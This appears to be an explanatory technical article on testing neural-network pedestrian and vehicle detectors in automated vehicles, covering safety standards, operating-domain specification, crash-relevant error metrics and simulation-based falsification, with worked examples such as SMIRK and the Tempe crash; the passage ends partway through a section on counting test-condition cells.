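# Verification and validation of learned perception in automated vehicles: finding the conditions where performance is doubtful

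## What a learned perception component does and what its testing must show

An automated vehicle repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans a path, and acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) produce pixels and distances, but the software that plans the path needs statements such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". Neural networks now do much of this translation. Engineers train a network on labelled examples until its output matches the labels, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The part of the driving system built this way is its learned perception component.

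Engineers can test a learned perception component on hundreds of thousands of images and still cover only a small fraction of what it will encounter on the road. They usually summarize the results as an average score. Even when that average is good, the component may fail often in particular conditions, such as rain after dark, or engineers may not have tested it enough in those conditions to know. A main purpose of testing is to find such conditions.

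### From a camera frame to the brakes

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, is a convenient example because its developers published the code, images and test results. It runs only in a simulator and assists a driver instead of replacing one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes each step from sensor to brake.

The radar detects an object first, and a short program computes the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their present motion. If that time is under 4 seconds, the program passes the newest camera image to the pedestrian detector. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 m in 4 seconds. The detector is a network with roughly 7.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It divides the image into a grid and proposes boxes that might contain a pedestrian, each with a confidence score between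 0 and 1. SMIRK's cut-off for a pedestrian is 0.448. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of hand-written rules rejects impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

During training, the network processes images, a program compares its boxes with the correct ones, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the difference. Because a network can do well on images it has already processed, its performance should be measured on data not used in training. SMIRK's developers had eight simulated human figures. They used three for development and two for their own tests, and kept the other three, including the only child, for a final test by engineers who had not built the network.

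The component can fail to find a pedestrian who is there (a missed detection) or report one who is not (a false detection), which may make the car brake unnecessarily. Lowering the confidence cut-off reduces missed detections but increases false ones. SMIRK's developers rated a missed detection as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake after one, whereas nobody can counteract sudden braking caused by a false detection.

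Scoring also needs a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box A and the correct box B share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

If a correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far right, the IoU falls to 0.33. SMIRK's developers required an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first prediction counts as correct and the second as a false detection. Yet if the pedestrian is on a collision course, braking is the right response to both. Borg and colleagues make this point about their own results, and it is a reason to be wary of treating image scores as driving errors.

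### Verification, validation and the limits of code review

Verification checks whether the component meets its stated requirement. Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*, give the customary question: "Are we building the system right?" Validation checks whether the requirement itself is right for the road. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation data" for images on which they tune settings. That sense is unrelated.)

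One SMIRK requirement allows the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, counted image by image. In the developers' own test, it missed 173 in 61,845 images, or 0.28%, so it easily passed verification. Validation must establish whether a 7% miss rate is tolerable and whether another requirement should cover only upright pedestrians. A detector could fully meet that second requirement and still fail to detect someone who has fallen in the road, and more testing against it would not reveal the problem.

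Carmakers had an established way to verify software before they began using neural networks. ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software, calls for engineers to inspect the code and measure how much of it their tests execute. This works when people wrote the logic, because a reviewer can find the line that compares a distance with a limit and trace it to its requirement. A neural network's code is a small set of arithmetic operations applied to millions of parameters, and almost any image exercises nearly all of that code. A test on one photograph of an empty road could therefore reach close to full code coverage without showing whether the network detects children at dusk.

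Line-by-line requirements fail for a related reason. In *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae of the car-parts supplier DENSO point out that engineers cannot write a trained model's specification in advance. They use learning because they cannot specify the parameters by hand. They can, however, record the network structure, training data, settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the training, and they can design the test data. In the paper's invented example, 40% of test cases come from fine days and 10% from rainy nights, and the detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians in the first condition and 85% in the second. The requirement then applies to a set of operating conditions instead of a line of code.

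### Operating conditions and ISO 21448

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving or driver assistance function is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, light and weather. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, and any claim that SMIRK is safe applies only within it. Its developers described the ODD with a taxonomy from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves at less than 15 km/h.

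Inside the ODD, a network can miss a pedestrian while every chip works and every program runs as its authors intended. ISO 26262 does not cover that case. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), does. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous, which gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
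| **Known** | The system copes, and tests confirm it | Developers must change the system or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, though nobody has checked | Developers must search for these scenarios and estimate how often the vehicle will meet one |

Verification covers known hazardous scenarios, and validation searches for unknown ones. When validation finds a new hazardous scenario, developers add it to the known ones and either modify the system or justify the remaining risk. They can never be certain that they have found every hazardous scenario, because there is no complete list to check against.

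Much of the SOTIF work consists of looking for triggering conditions. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, according to the summary of the standard in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026). Low sun can be one, as can a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) documents the stop sign case with a real vehicle. At 10 mph the networks' initially high confidence in the sign collapsed, and at 25 mph detection failed in a way the authors call systemic.

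*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses the example of a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles to distinguish a triggering condition from the insufficiencies it exposes. The vehicle cannot correctly predict what the hidden pedestrian will do, which is a functional insufficiency. Nobody specified that the ODD contains hidden areas where people may stand, which is a specification insufficiency. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area, which exposes both. Better training might help with the functional insufficiency, but fixing the specification insufficiency requires rewriting the requirements.

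### How an average hides a weak region

In a made-up example, a requirement allows a detector to miss 1% of pedestrians, and engineers test it on 10,000 encounters. An encounter is one meeting with one road user, however many camera frames it spans.

| Conditions | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Rain by day | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Rain at night | 100 | 20 | 20% |
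| All | 10,000 | 42 | 0.42% |

The detector passes by a wide margin, although it misses one in five pedestrians on rainy nights. The overall rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If half the encounters happened on rainy nights and half on clear days, the same detector would miss about 10% of pedestrians.

SMIRK's results follow the same pattern. In the developers' own test, the detector found 99.86% of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues then scored selected groups of images separately, and the detector found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly out of view because they were entering or leaving the picture. This group made up 778 of the 139,526 images but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. If the detector had missed all 778, it would still have found 99.4% of pedestrians overall. It was also weak on this group in the independent test, where it found 84%.

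A region of doubtful performance is a describable set of operating conditions, like this one, in which the component has not been shown to meet its requirement. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to identify and report cases where a system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. The doubt can have three sources, and each needs different work.

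A condition is **known weak** when tests show that the component misses its requirement in it. SMIRK's detector missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the picture, so that group is known weak if the 7% limit applies to it. The developers applied the limit to the images as a whole and, in the independent test, to children separately, but not to this group. It is less clear whether the weakness would cause a crash. The miss rate is measured on single frames, and in 25 simulated drives toward a pedestrian the system braked every time and avoided a collision in 23.

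Performance in a condition is **undecided** when tests exist but are too few to settle the matter. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, examined pedestrian detection on 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset, of which a brightness filter tagged only two (0.2%) as night. A perfect result on two frames could come from an excellent night detector or a poor one, and a confidence interval would show that uncertainty. Larger datasets can have the same problem. Patel and Jung tested lidar detection of cars with a procedure that can find that a performance target holds in a new condition, does not hold, or remains undetermined. Frames from one recording resemble each other, so the recording is the independent unit. Counted by recording, the data in KITTI and nuScenes, two standard research datasets, could not show that any target was met. Counting frames instead made the same data appear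 to prove failures in rain and at long distance.

A region is **unexamined** when no test falls in it or nobody has thought to describe it. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard because that person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. SMIRK's image collection has no skateboarders, and its figures walk or run at 4 m/s or less.

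These labels describe the state of the evidence, while the four SOTIF areas describe the scenarios themselves. An undecided region may turn out to be harmless with enough data, but more testing will not improve performance in a region already known to be weak.

### How carmakers first stated the problem

In 2017 several Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, held six workshops with researchers on how to verify systems that contain deep neural networks. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports the discussions, along with a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners. Twenty-nine respondents agreed that their organisations considered verification and validation of machine learning particularly challenging, and 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The survey used a convenience sample in which 20 respondents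 came from the car industry and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so these figures are weak evidence.

The workshops' open questions remain more relevant today. Participants asked what complete test coverage would mean for a network if ISO 26262 demands it, whether a misclassification can be treated like a random hardware failure with a target rate, and which accuracy measure belongs in a requirement. Academic papers tended to focus on formal proof, control theory and probabilistic methods, whereas the practitioners at the workshops rated simulated test cases as most promising. They also favoured a "safety cage", a separate function that monitors the network's input and hands control to conventional software when that input looks unfamiliar. SMIRK's second network derives from this idea.

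ISO 21448 was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote, and they did not know its contents. Carmakers now have that standard, ISO/PAS 8800, and at least one complete public safety case, the one for SMIRK. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The coverage question is still open in practice. In 2026, Patel and Jung searched the literature on lidar detection for studies that tested whether an uncertainty threshold chosen under one condition still met its limit under another, and found none.

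Engineers first set requirements by deciding which perception errors could cause a crash and how often the vehicle may make them. They describe the operating conditions in enough detail to assign each test to a set of conditions, then measure the error rate in each set. Because nobody can list every condition in advance, they also search recorded data and simulations for failures in conditions they did not list. For some narrow properties, they can prove that no failure exists. These steps may leave some doubt, so a monitor has to recognise doubtful conditions during driving. The developers repair the weaknesses they have found or restrict where the vehicle may drive. Finally, they argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

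## Which perception errors can cause a crash

If a detector misses a pedestrian 80 m ahead on a city street but finds her at 60 m, the error has no effect on the drive, whereas missing her at 20 m can kill her. To tell such errors apart, engineers start from a hazard, such as hitting a person crossing the road, and work backwards through the brakes and the planning software to the last moment at which a detection can still prevent the collision.

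### From a hazard to a detection distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) toward a pedestrian standing in its lane. It can brake at 8 m/s², and it needs 0.5 s from a stable detection to full braking. The car covers 6.9 m in that half second. Braking from speed v to a standstill at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is another 12.1 m here. With t for the delay, the required detection distance d is

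d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 6.9 m + 12.1 m ≈ 19 m

The component must therefore have a stable detection by the time the pedestrian is 19 m away, and engineers would add a margin. If the detection comes at 15 m, about 0.3 s late, only 8.1 m remain for braking, and the car hits her at 29 km/h.

The distance changes with speed, delay and grip:

| Speed | Brakes at 8 m/s², 0.5 s delay | Brakes at 8 m/s², 1 s delay | Brakes at 4 m/s², 0.5 s delay |
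|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 13 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 26 m | 31 m |
| 70 km/h | 33 m | 43 m | 57 m |

The last column is for a slippery road. On such a road, a fixed requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 m, like SMIRK's, would be more than enough at 30 km/h but too short at 70 km/h. Rain lengthens the braking distance and can also shorten the distance at which a camera detects a person.

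In addition to computing time, the delay in many systems includes a wait for several frames to agree, which suppresses false detections. At 10 frames per second, waiting for five more frames adds half a second, so at 50 km/h the first detection must come at 26 m instead of 19 m.

Sometimes no detector can meet the requirement. If parked vans hide the pedestrian until she is 15 m away, even instant detection is too late at 50 km/h. Setting d to 15 m and solving for v gives 12 m/s, or 43 km/h, so the planning software needs its own requirement to pass parked vans no faster than that.

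### How changing classifications delayed a response in Tempe

The calculation assumes that a detection stays stable once the component has made it. This was not the case on 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

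Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane, and did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It detected the danger 1.2 s before impact. Uber had programmed the software to then wait one second to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 s before it hit her.

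Under the assumptions of the braking example, a car at 70 km/h needs 33 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.7 s at that speed. The first detection in Tempe came almost 4 s before the last point from which the car could have stopped in time. A test that checked only whether the sensors detected an object would have scored the approach as a success. The requirement must also cover the object's class and predicted path, and how long they stay consistent.

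The NTSB also found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is a gap in the specification rather than a network error. It gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### From missed frames to a crash rate

A detection distance does not settle how often the component may miss it. In published safety cases, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found no argument that connects the two levels. One earlier template has a permitted number of crashes per million miles at the top. At the bottom is a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. Nothing in between explains how the second figure affects the first. Their own template links them by multiplying three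 probabilities:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error pattern)

The scenario is a driving situation in which a wrong action by the car leads to a crash, and the error pattern is a sequence of perception errors that would cause that action. Engineers can estimate the first and third factors from traffic data, physics and simulation. Retraining the network normally changes only the second.

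In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. It detects objects in lidar scans with a network called PointPillars, which runs at 10 frames per second. A tracking program remembers each object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Salay and colleagues calculated and simulated how long braking could be interrupted before a crash became unavoidable. The shortest dangerous interruption was 0.48 s, starting 19.65 m from the stopped car, with the approaching car accelerating during the interruption. That is about five frames on top of the nine the tracker covers, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

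On frames from the KITTI dataset with a car directly ahead, the detector missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error gives upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the car in 14 or more of them is at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the overall bound is about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

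With one approach every 500 m, and cautiously assuming that every such pattern ends in a crash, this allows one crash per 5,000 km, which is too many to release a vehicle. But almost nine-tenths of that figure comes from crowded scenes, which make up only about 4% of the data and in which the detector did slightly better than elsewhere. The bound is high there because the sample has only 67 frames. It is therefore still unclear whether the detector is good enough in crowded scenes, and more test data might lower the bound without any change to the network.

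The independence assumption could instead make the estimate too low. The authors concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every frame. In the extreme case, a 5% miss rate comes entirely from cars that the detector never finds. One approach in 20 would then contain the dangerous pattern, instead of 1 in 87,000. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a requirement has to be stated per encounter rather than per frame to distinguish them.

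### Measures that weigh errors by their consequences

In that example only the car directly ahead counted, whereas standard scores count every object. The most common score, mean average precision, combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across many confidence cut-offs and object classes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores penalise missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

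Researchers have proposed many ways to weigh errors by relevance, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts them into measures based on distance, time and reachability. Distance is the simplest but ignores speed. Time to collision, which SMIRK also uses, divides the gap by the closing speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 2 s. This assumes that both road users keep their present speed. A reachability measure instead calculates every position each road user could reach within set limits on acceleration, and checks whether those areas overlap. *EPSM* (2025) adds the severity of the collision that a missed detection could cause.

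Another approach runs the planning software twice, once on the detector's output and once on the correct labels, and measures how far the two planned paths diverge. Of these approaches, this one most directly measures how perception errors affect driving, but the result depends on the planner. It also gives no physical quantity, such as distance or braking force, for an individual error.

Kaul and colleagues measure the effort that an error would demand from the car. They use the braking formula in reverse, with the distance R to the object known and the deceleration unknown. For a stationary object:

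a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

With the speed and delay of the first example, a pedestrian still undetected at 50 m would require gentle braking, at 2.2 m/s². The required braking rises to 4.2 m/s² at 30 m and 12 m/s² at 15 m, which is more than tyres can normally deliver. The measure for each missed object is the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss. For a false detection, or phantom, the measure is the speed the car would lose while the phantom lasts.

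When these measures were applied to three detection systems on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds chosen for critical ones. The measures also changed how the systems ranked. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more speed loss in total. Time to collision, an older measure, missed cases that the new measure identified. Of 3,237 undetected objects that would have required braking harder than 3 m/s², 42% never came within 2 s of a collision by the older measure.

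That last result needs careful interpretation because the calculation ignores lanes and road edges. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the automated vehicle's path, with median sideways distances above 20 m. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to pick out errors to examine, not to certify safety.

They also report braking and steering effort separately. In one recording, a system missed a car ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding the car by braking would have required the maximum deceleration, but a gentle lane change would have been enough. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead combines detection quality, relevance and time into one value, which makes systems easy to compare but would hide the difference between braking and steering effort. A single value is also of little use for setting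 a requirement, since an engineer cannot trace it back to a distance or a delay.

### Searching only where the classifier can change the outcome

These measures estimate consequences from recorded data, in which the car never reacts to the error. A simulator can include the reaction, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values. Falsification is a directed search for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduces the search by first working out where the network's answer matters. The method has four steps.

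1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier and simulate braking from many combinations of starting speed and distance. Record which combinations end in a collision.
2. Repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong. The conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one form the "region of uncertainty".
3. Test the real network on images that correspond to this region, and collect its errors.
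4. Put those errors back into the full simulation to see which of them cause a collision.

Outside the region, the car either crashes even when the classifier is always right, so the classifier does not cause the crash, or stops even when the classifier is always wrong.

The first experiment modeled a vehicle with an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car, at starting speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 m. The vehicle had to avoid hitting the car. It used radar to measure distances up to 30 m and a camera with an image classifier beyond that, so the classifier could affect the outcome only from 30 m outward.

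Dreossi and colleagues pasted a car into a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They chose 1,000 combinations, spaced more evenly than random ones would be, and ran the resulting pictures through two public image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. From the results they built a simple approximation of each network to show where errors clustered. The approximations disagreed with the real networks on 8.7% of 300 random test pictures for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3, so they could serve only as a guide to where errors might be. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and miss cars in the middle of the road.

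In the full simulation, missing a car led to a collision at 25 mph and 40 m, at 27 mph and 45 m, and at 31 mph and 56 m. Other candidates were harmless, such as a miss at 25 mph and 45 m, where the car stopped in time. With the obstacle moved to one side of the road in the 27 mph case, AlexNet recognised it and there was no collision. Inception-v3 made an isolated error on a car 4.9 m away, which had no effect because the system was already relying on radar at that distance.

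A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay stops in 13 m, so a radar with a 30 m range should have been enough to prevent the simulated collision at that speed. The simulated controller evidently reacted later or braked more gently. The region of uncertainty is therefore specific to the whole vehicle, and engineers can shrink it by improving the brakes or the radar as well as the network.

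The second experiment connected a small eight-layer network to a driving simulator built for teaching. The network had learned to detect cows from 1,000 road images and reached 95% validation accuracy. The authors searched directly over the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, this time without the perfect and always-wrong classifiers. They found a cluster of errors and one isolated error. Most of the misclassified images they replayed led to a collision, but they did not report how many.

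### The boundary between safe and hazardous behaviour

Testing only a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong misses some failures. A car might cope with either constant answer but fail when the answers alternate, and in Tempe the output kept changing. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, MLCSHE, that searches over whole sequences of outputs. It replaces the network's output with invented detections and looks for combinations of driving scenario and component behaviour at the edge between safe and unsafe, which the paper calls the hazard boundary. Because this boundary does not depend on a particular trained network, developers could keep using it after retraining, provided that the rest of the vehicle stays the same.

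Pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator move partly at random, so nearly identical runs can end differently. The method therefore estimates the share of unsafe runs among similar combinations, and the experiment set the boundary at a share of 10%. A combination scores well if its estimated share, including the uncertainty of the estimate, is close to 10%.

Two searches run side by side, one over scenarios and the other over sequences of perception outputs. Neither can score its candidates alone, because a phantom pedestrian may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous at a junction. The simulator therefore runs each scenario with several output sequences, and each candidate receives the best score of any pair it belonged to. Each search builds its next generation from parts of high-scoring candidates, with random changes. It also keeps a small archive of its best candidate and some dissimilar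 ones to pair with candidates from the other search.

The experiment used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The requirement was to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. Seven numbers or categories described the scenario, and 22 described up to two invented obstacles. The experiment compared MLCSHE with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and outputs together as one candidate. Each method had ten runs of about 1,300 simulations, and each simulation took roughly five minutes. The table gives the average number of distinct combinations each method found near the boundary, using the middle of three settings for how different combinations had to be to count as distinct.

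| Estimated unsafe share must lie within | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% to 12.7% | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 5.5% to 14.5% | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 1% to 19% | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 0% to 28% | 101.6 | 29.8 | 17.0 |

MLCSHE found about three times as many combinations as the genetic algorithm when the tolerance was loose, but none when it was tight. The genetic algorithm concentrated on a few places and estimated them more precisely. The comparison may favour MLCSHE somewhat, because its settings were tuned on two benchmark problems, while the genetic algorithm's were taken from the literature. Random search did so badly under tight tolerances that guiding the search is clearly worthwhile.

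Each invented obstacle keeps one label and moves in a straight line across the image, so the search could not have produced the repeated changes of class in the Tempe crash. The search can also produce sequences that no real detector would output. The paper describes these as harmless for a runtime monitor, which would never encounter them. They are a problem for someone writing requirements, because they can lead to requirements for protection against errors that never happen.

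Both methods treat a simulated violation as a real one. Dreossi and colleagues need artificial images that affect the network as camera images would, and a hand-made rule that matches each image to a distance in the simulation. They also assume that the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. Sharifi and colleagues allow for randomness and do not need realistic images when they invent the detections, but they still depend on realistic braking, traffic and pedestrian movement. Only tests with real vehicles can show whether failures found by either method also occur on a real road.

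### A risk assessment of network limitations in 2026

The simulation experiments used research systems, and the networks in the 2017 experiments are now old. A more recent paper, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), also starts from hazards. It assesses five general weaknesses of neural networks in vehicles that drive themselves with a driver on call (automation level 3) or with no driver needed (level 4). It combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, because an attacker can exploit the same weakness that causes an accidental failure.

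| Limitation | Hazard | Risk from an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in conditions unlike the training data | Collision with an undetected object | High |
| Needs too much computing time | Late braking or steering | Medium to low |
| Gives no traceable reasons | Failures stay hidden during operation | Medium |
| Accepts physically impossible objects | Wrong manoeuvre for a false obstacle | Medium |
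| Changes its output after small changes to the input | Crash or missed detection | High |

ISO 26262 ratings also depend on whether a driver could still prevent the harm. In their 2026 assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues assume that the driver may not be watching the road. They rate late perception in the worst class because nobody could take over in time, and false obstacles one class better because a driver may regain control. SMIRK's developers noted that a driver can still brake after a missed detection, because SMIRK assists someone who is watching the road. The same perception error can therefore need a stricter limit when a carmaker moves a detector from driver assistance to automated driving.

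The ratings are judgements, not based on measured failure rates, and the resulting safety goals are broad. One goal is to deliver perception results within "safety-critical deadlines". Engineers can use the braking formula to set a specific deadline, since every extra 0.1 s at 50 km/h adds 1.4 m to the required detection distance. Another goal is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. Engineers cannot test that until they decide which conditions it includes and how often the component may fail in each.

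## Describing the operating conditions and checking that tests cover them

An instruction to test a detector "in good weather" is of little use, because two teams can disagree about whether drizzle counts. Engineers therefore break the operational design domain (ODD) down into attributes, such as rainfall or road type, and give each attribute a fixed set of values. They can then tag every test image with its values and check which combinations are missing from the tests.

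### Attributes and their values

ISO 34503, the international standard for these lists, sorts operating conditions into three groups (ISO, 2023). Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, tunnels and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the automated vehicle and other road users. The standard divides each group into narrower attributes.

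An earlier specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI) informed the standard. For many attributes, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020) suggests values that an engineer can measure:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | Light (under 2.5 mm/h), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100), cloudburst (over 100) |
| Snowfall, by visibility | Light (over 1 km), moderate (0.5 to 1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
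| Ambient light | Day (over 2,000 lux), low light (1 to 2,000), night (under 1) |
| Road surface condition | Icy, flooded, mirage, snow, standing water, wet, contaminated |

A lit street at midnight typically receives around 10 lux, so these bands class it as low light instead of night. The rain bands follow weather reporting, and a detector's performance may start to drop at some other rate. BSI allows developers to choose different bands.

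BSI withdrew this edition in March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503.

The 2020 list has one agent type, "vulnerable road users", for everyone on the road without a vehicle body around them. A crouching child in a dark coat and an upright adult in a yellow jacket therefore get the same label, although they look very different in a camera image. Perception developers need a finer ontology, which is a list of the kinds of object, their properties and the relations between them. For a pedestrian, the properties could include age group, pose, clothing and the share of the body that other objects hide. A relation could be "stands behind a parked van", which makes it likely that the van hides part of the pedestrian. The 2025 guide includes extra attributes for vulnerable road users, according to BSI's description of its scope.

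Combinations of details such as vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers can affect a detector's output. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) illustrates this with four such combinations, with every object in the same position.

### Conditions the vehicle is designed for and conditions it meets

A list of attributes describes the world, while an ODD describes one particular vehicle. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates the two mathematically. If attribute 1 can take any value in a set D₁, attribute 2 any value in D₂, and so on, the operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations:

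OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the subset of these combinations that satisfies every statement in the vehicle's specification. In Shakeri's example, the vehicle may drive only on motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Before speed is considered, an operational domain with three road types and pedestrians either present or absent has six combinations, and the ODD contains one of them.

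ISO 34503 defines the target operational domain as the conditions in the place where the vehicle will be used. If a shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow and it snows in the city ten days a year, the target operational domain includes conditions that the shuttle was not designed for. The operator must keep it off the road on those days or give it a safe way to stop. The standard also defines the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The vehicle itself has to compare these conditions with its ODD while driving.

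Some limits depend on each other. In one of BSI's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. A checklist that gives the permitted values of each attribute separately cannot express this, but a logical statement such as "not (rain and speed above 40 mph)" can.

A specification also needs a rule for attributes it leaves out. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the vehicle may operate at every value of an unmentioned attribute, so omitting smoke amounts to claiming that the vehicle can drive in any smoke. The opposite rule, forbidding whatever the specification omits, would prevent the vehicle from driving at all, since every street contains something unlisted. Only the permissive rule is workable, but under it each forgotten attribute becomes an untested claim about the conditions the vehicle can handle.

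### What engineers found hard about stating the context

"Good weather" is a real example from *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), an interview study with 13 people about defining the operating context of perception functions that use machine learning. Seven worked for two large parts suppliers, four for carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration.

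The interviewees disagreed on where to start when defining an operational design domain (ODD). One described starting with a use case, identifying the context in which it occurs, and deriving the ODD from that context. Another started with an ODD, picked the use cases that fitted it, and then adjusted both "back and forth". The interviewees also had no accepted way to judge whether an ODD was complete. Some said this uncertainty led developers to start with an overly narrow ODD and widen it in small steps.

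Communication was also difficult, because the people who wrote the requirements often had no direct contact with those who built the function and did not always label assumptions as such. A developer could then mistake a guess about the road for an established fact. This matters more for a learned component than for ordinary software, because the choice of training images limits the component to certain conditions even if nobody writes them down.

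All the interviewees named the lack of a standard as a major obstacle. ISO 34503, published the following year, provides a common vocabulary, but BSI's taxonomy had been available since 2020 and had evidently not solved the problem for them. A common vocabulary also does not supply information that a carmaker leaves out. The sample is small and centres on one supplier, but ODD questions also came up in every interview in a second study, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023).

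Incomplete ODDs also make failures harder to classify. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and knew of no method that defines an ODD completely. If a detector misses a person in a carnival costume, engineers may not be able to tell whether the detector is weak inside the ODD or the vehicle has left it.

### Counting cells and combinations

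Choosing one value for each attribute defines a cell, such as "moderate rain, low light, wet road, child, dark clothing". Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. Some are impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day, but far too many remain to test them all.

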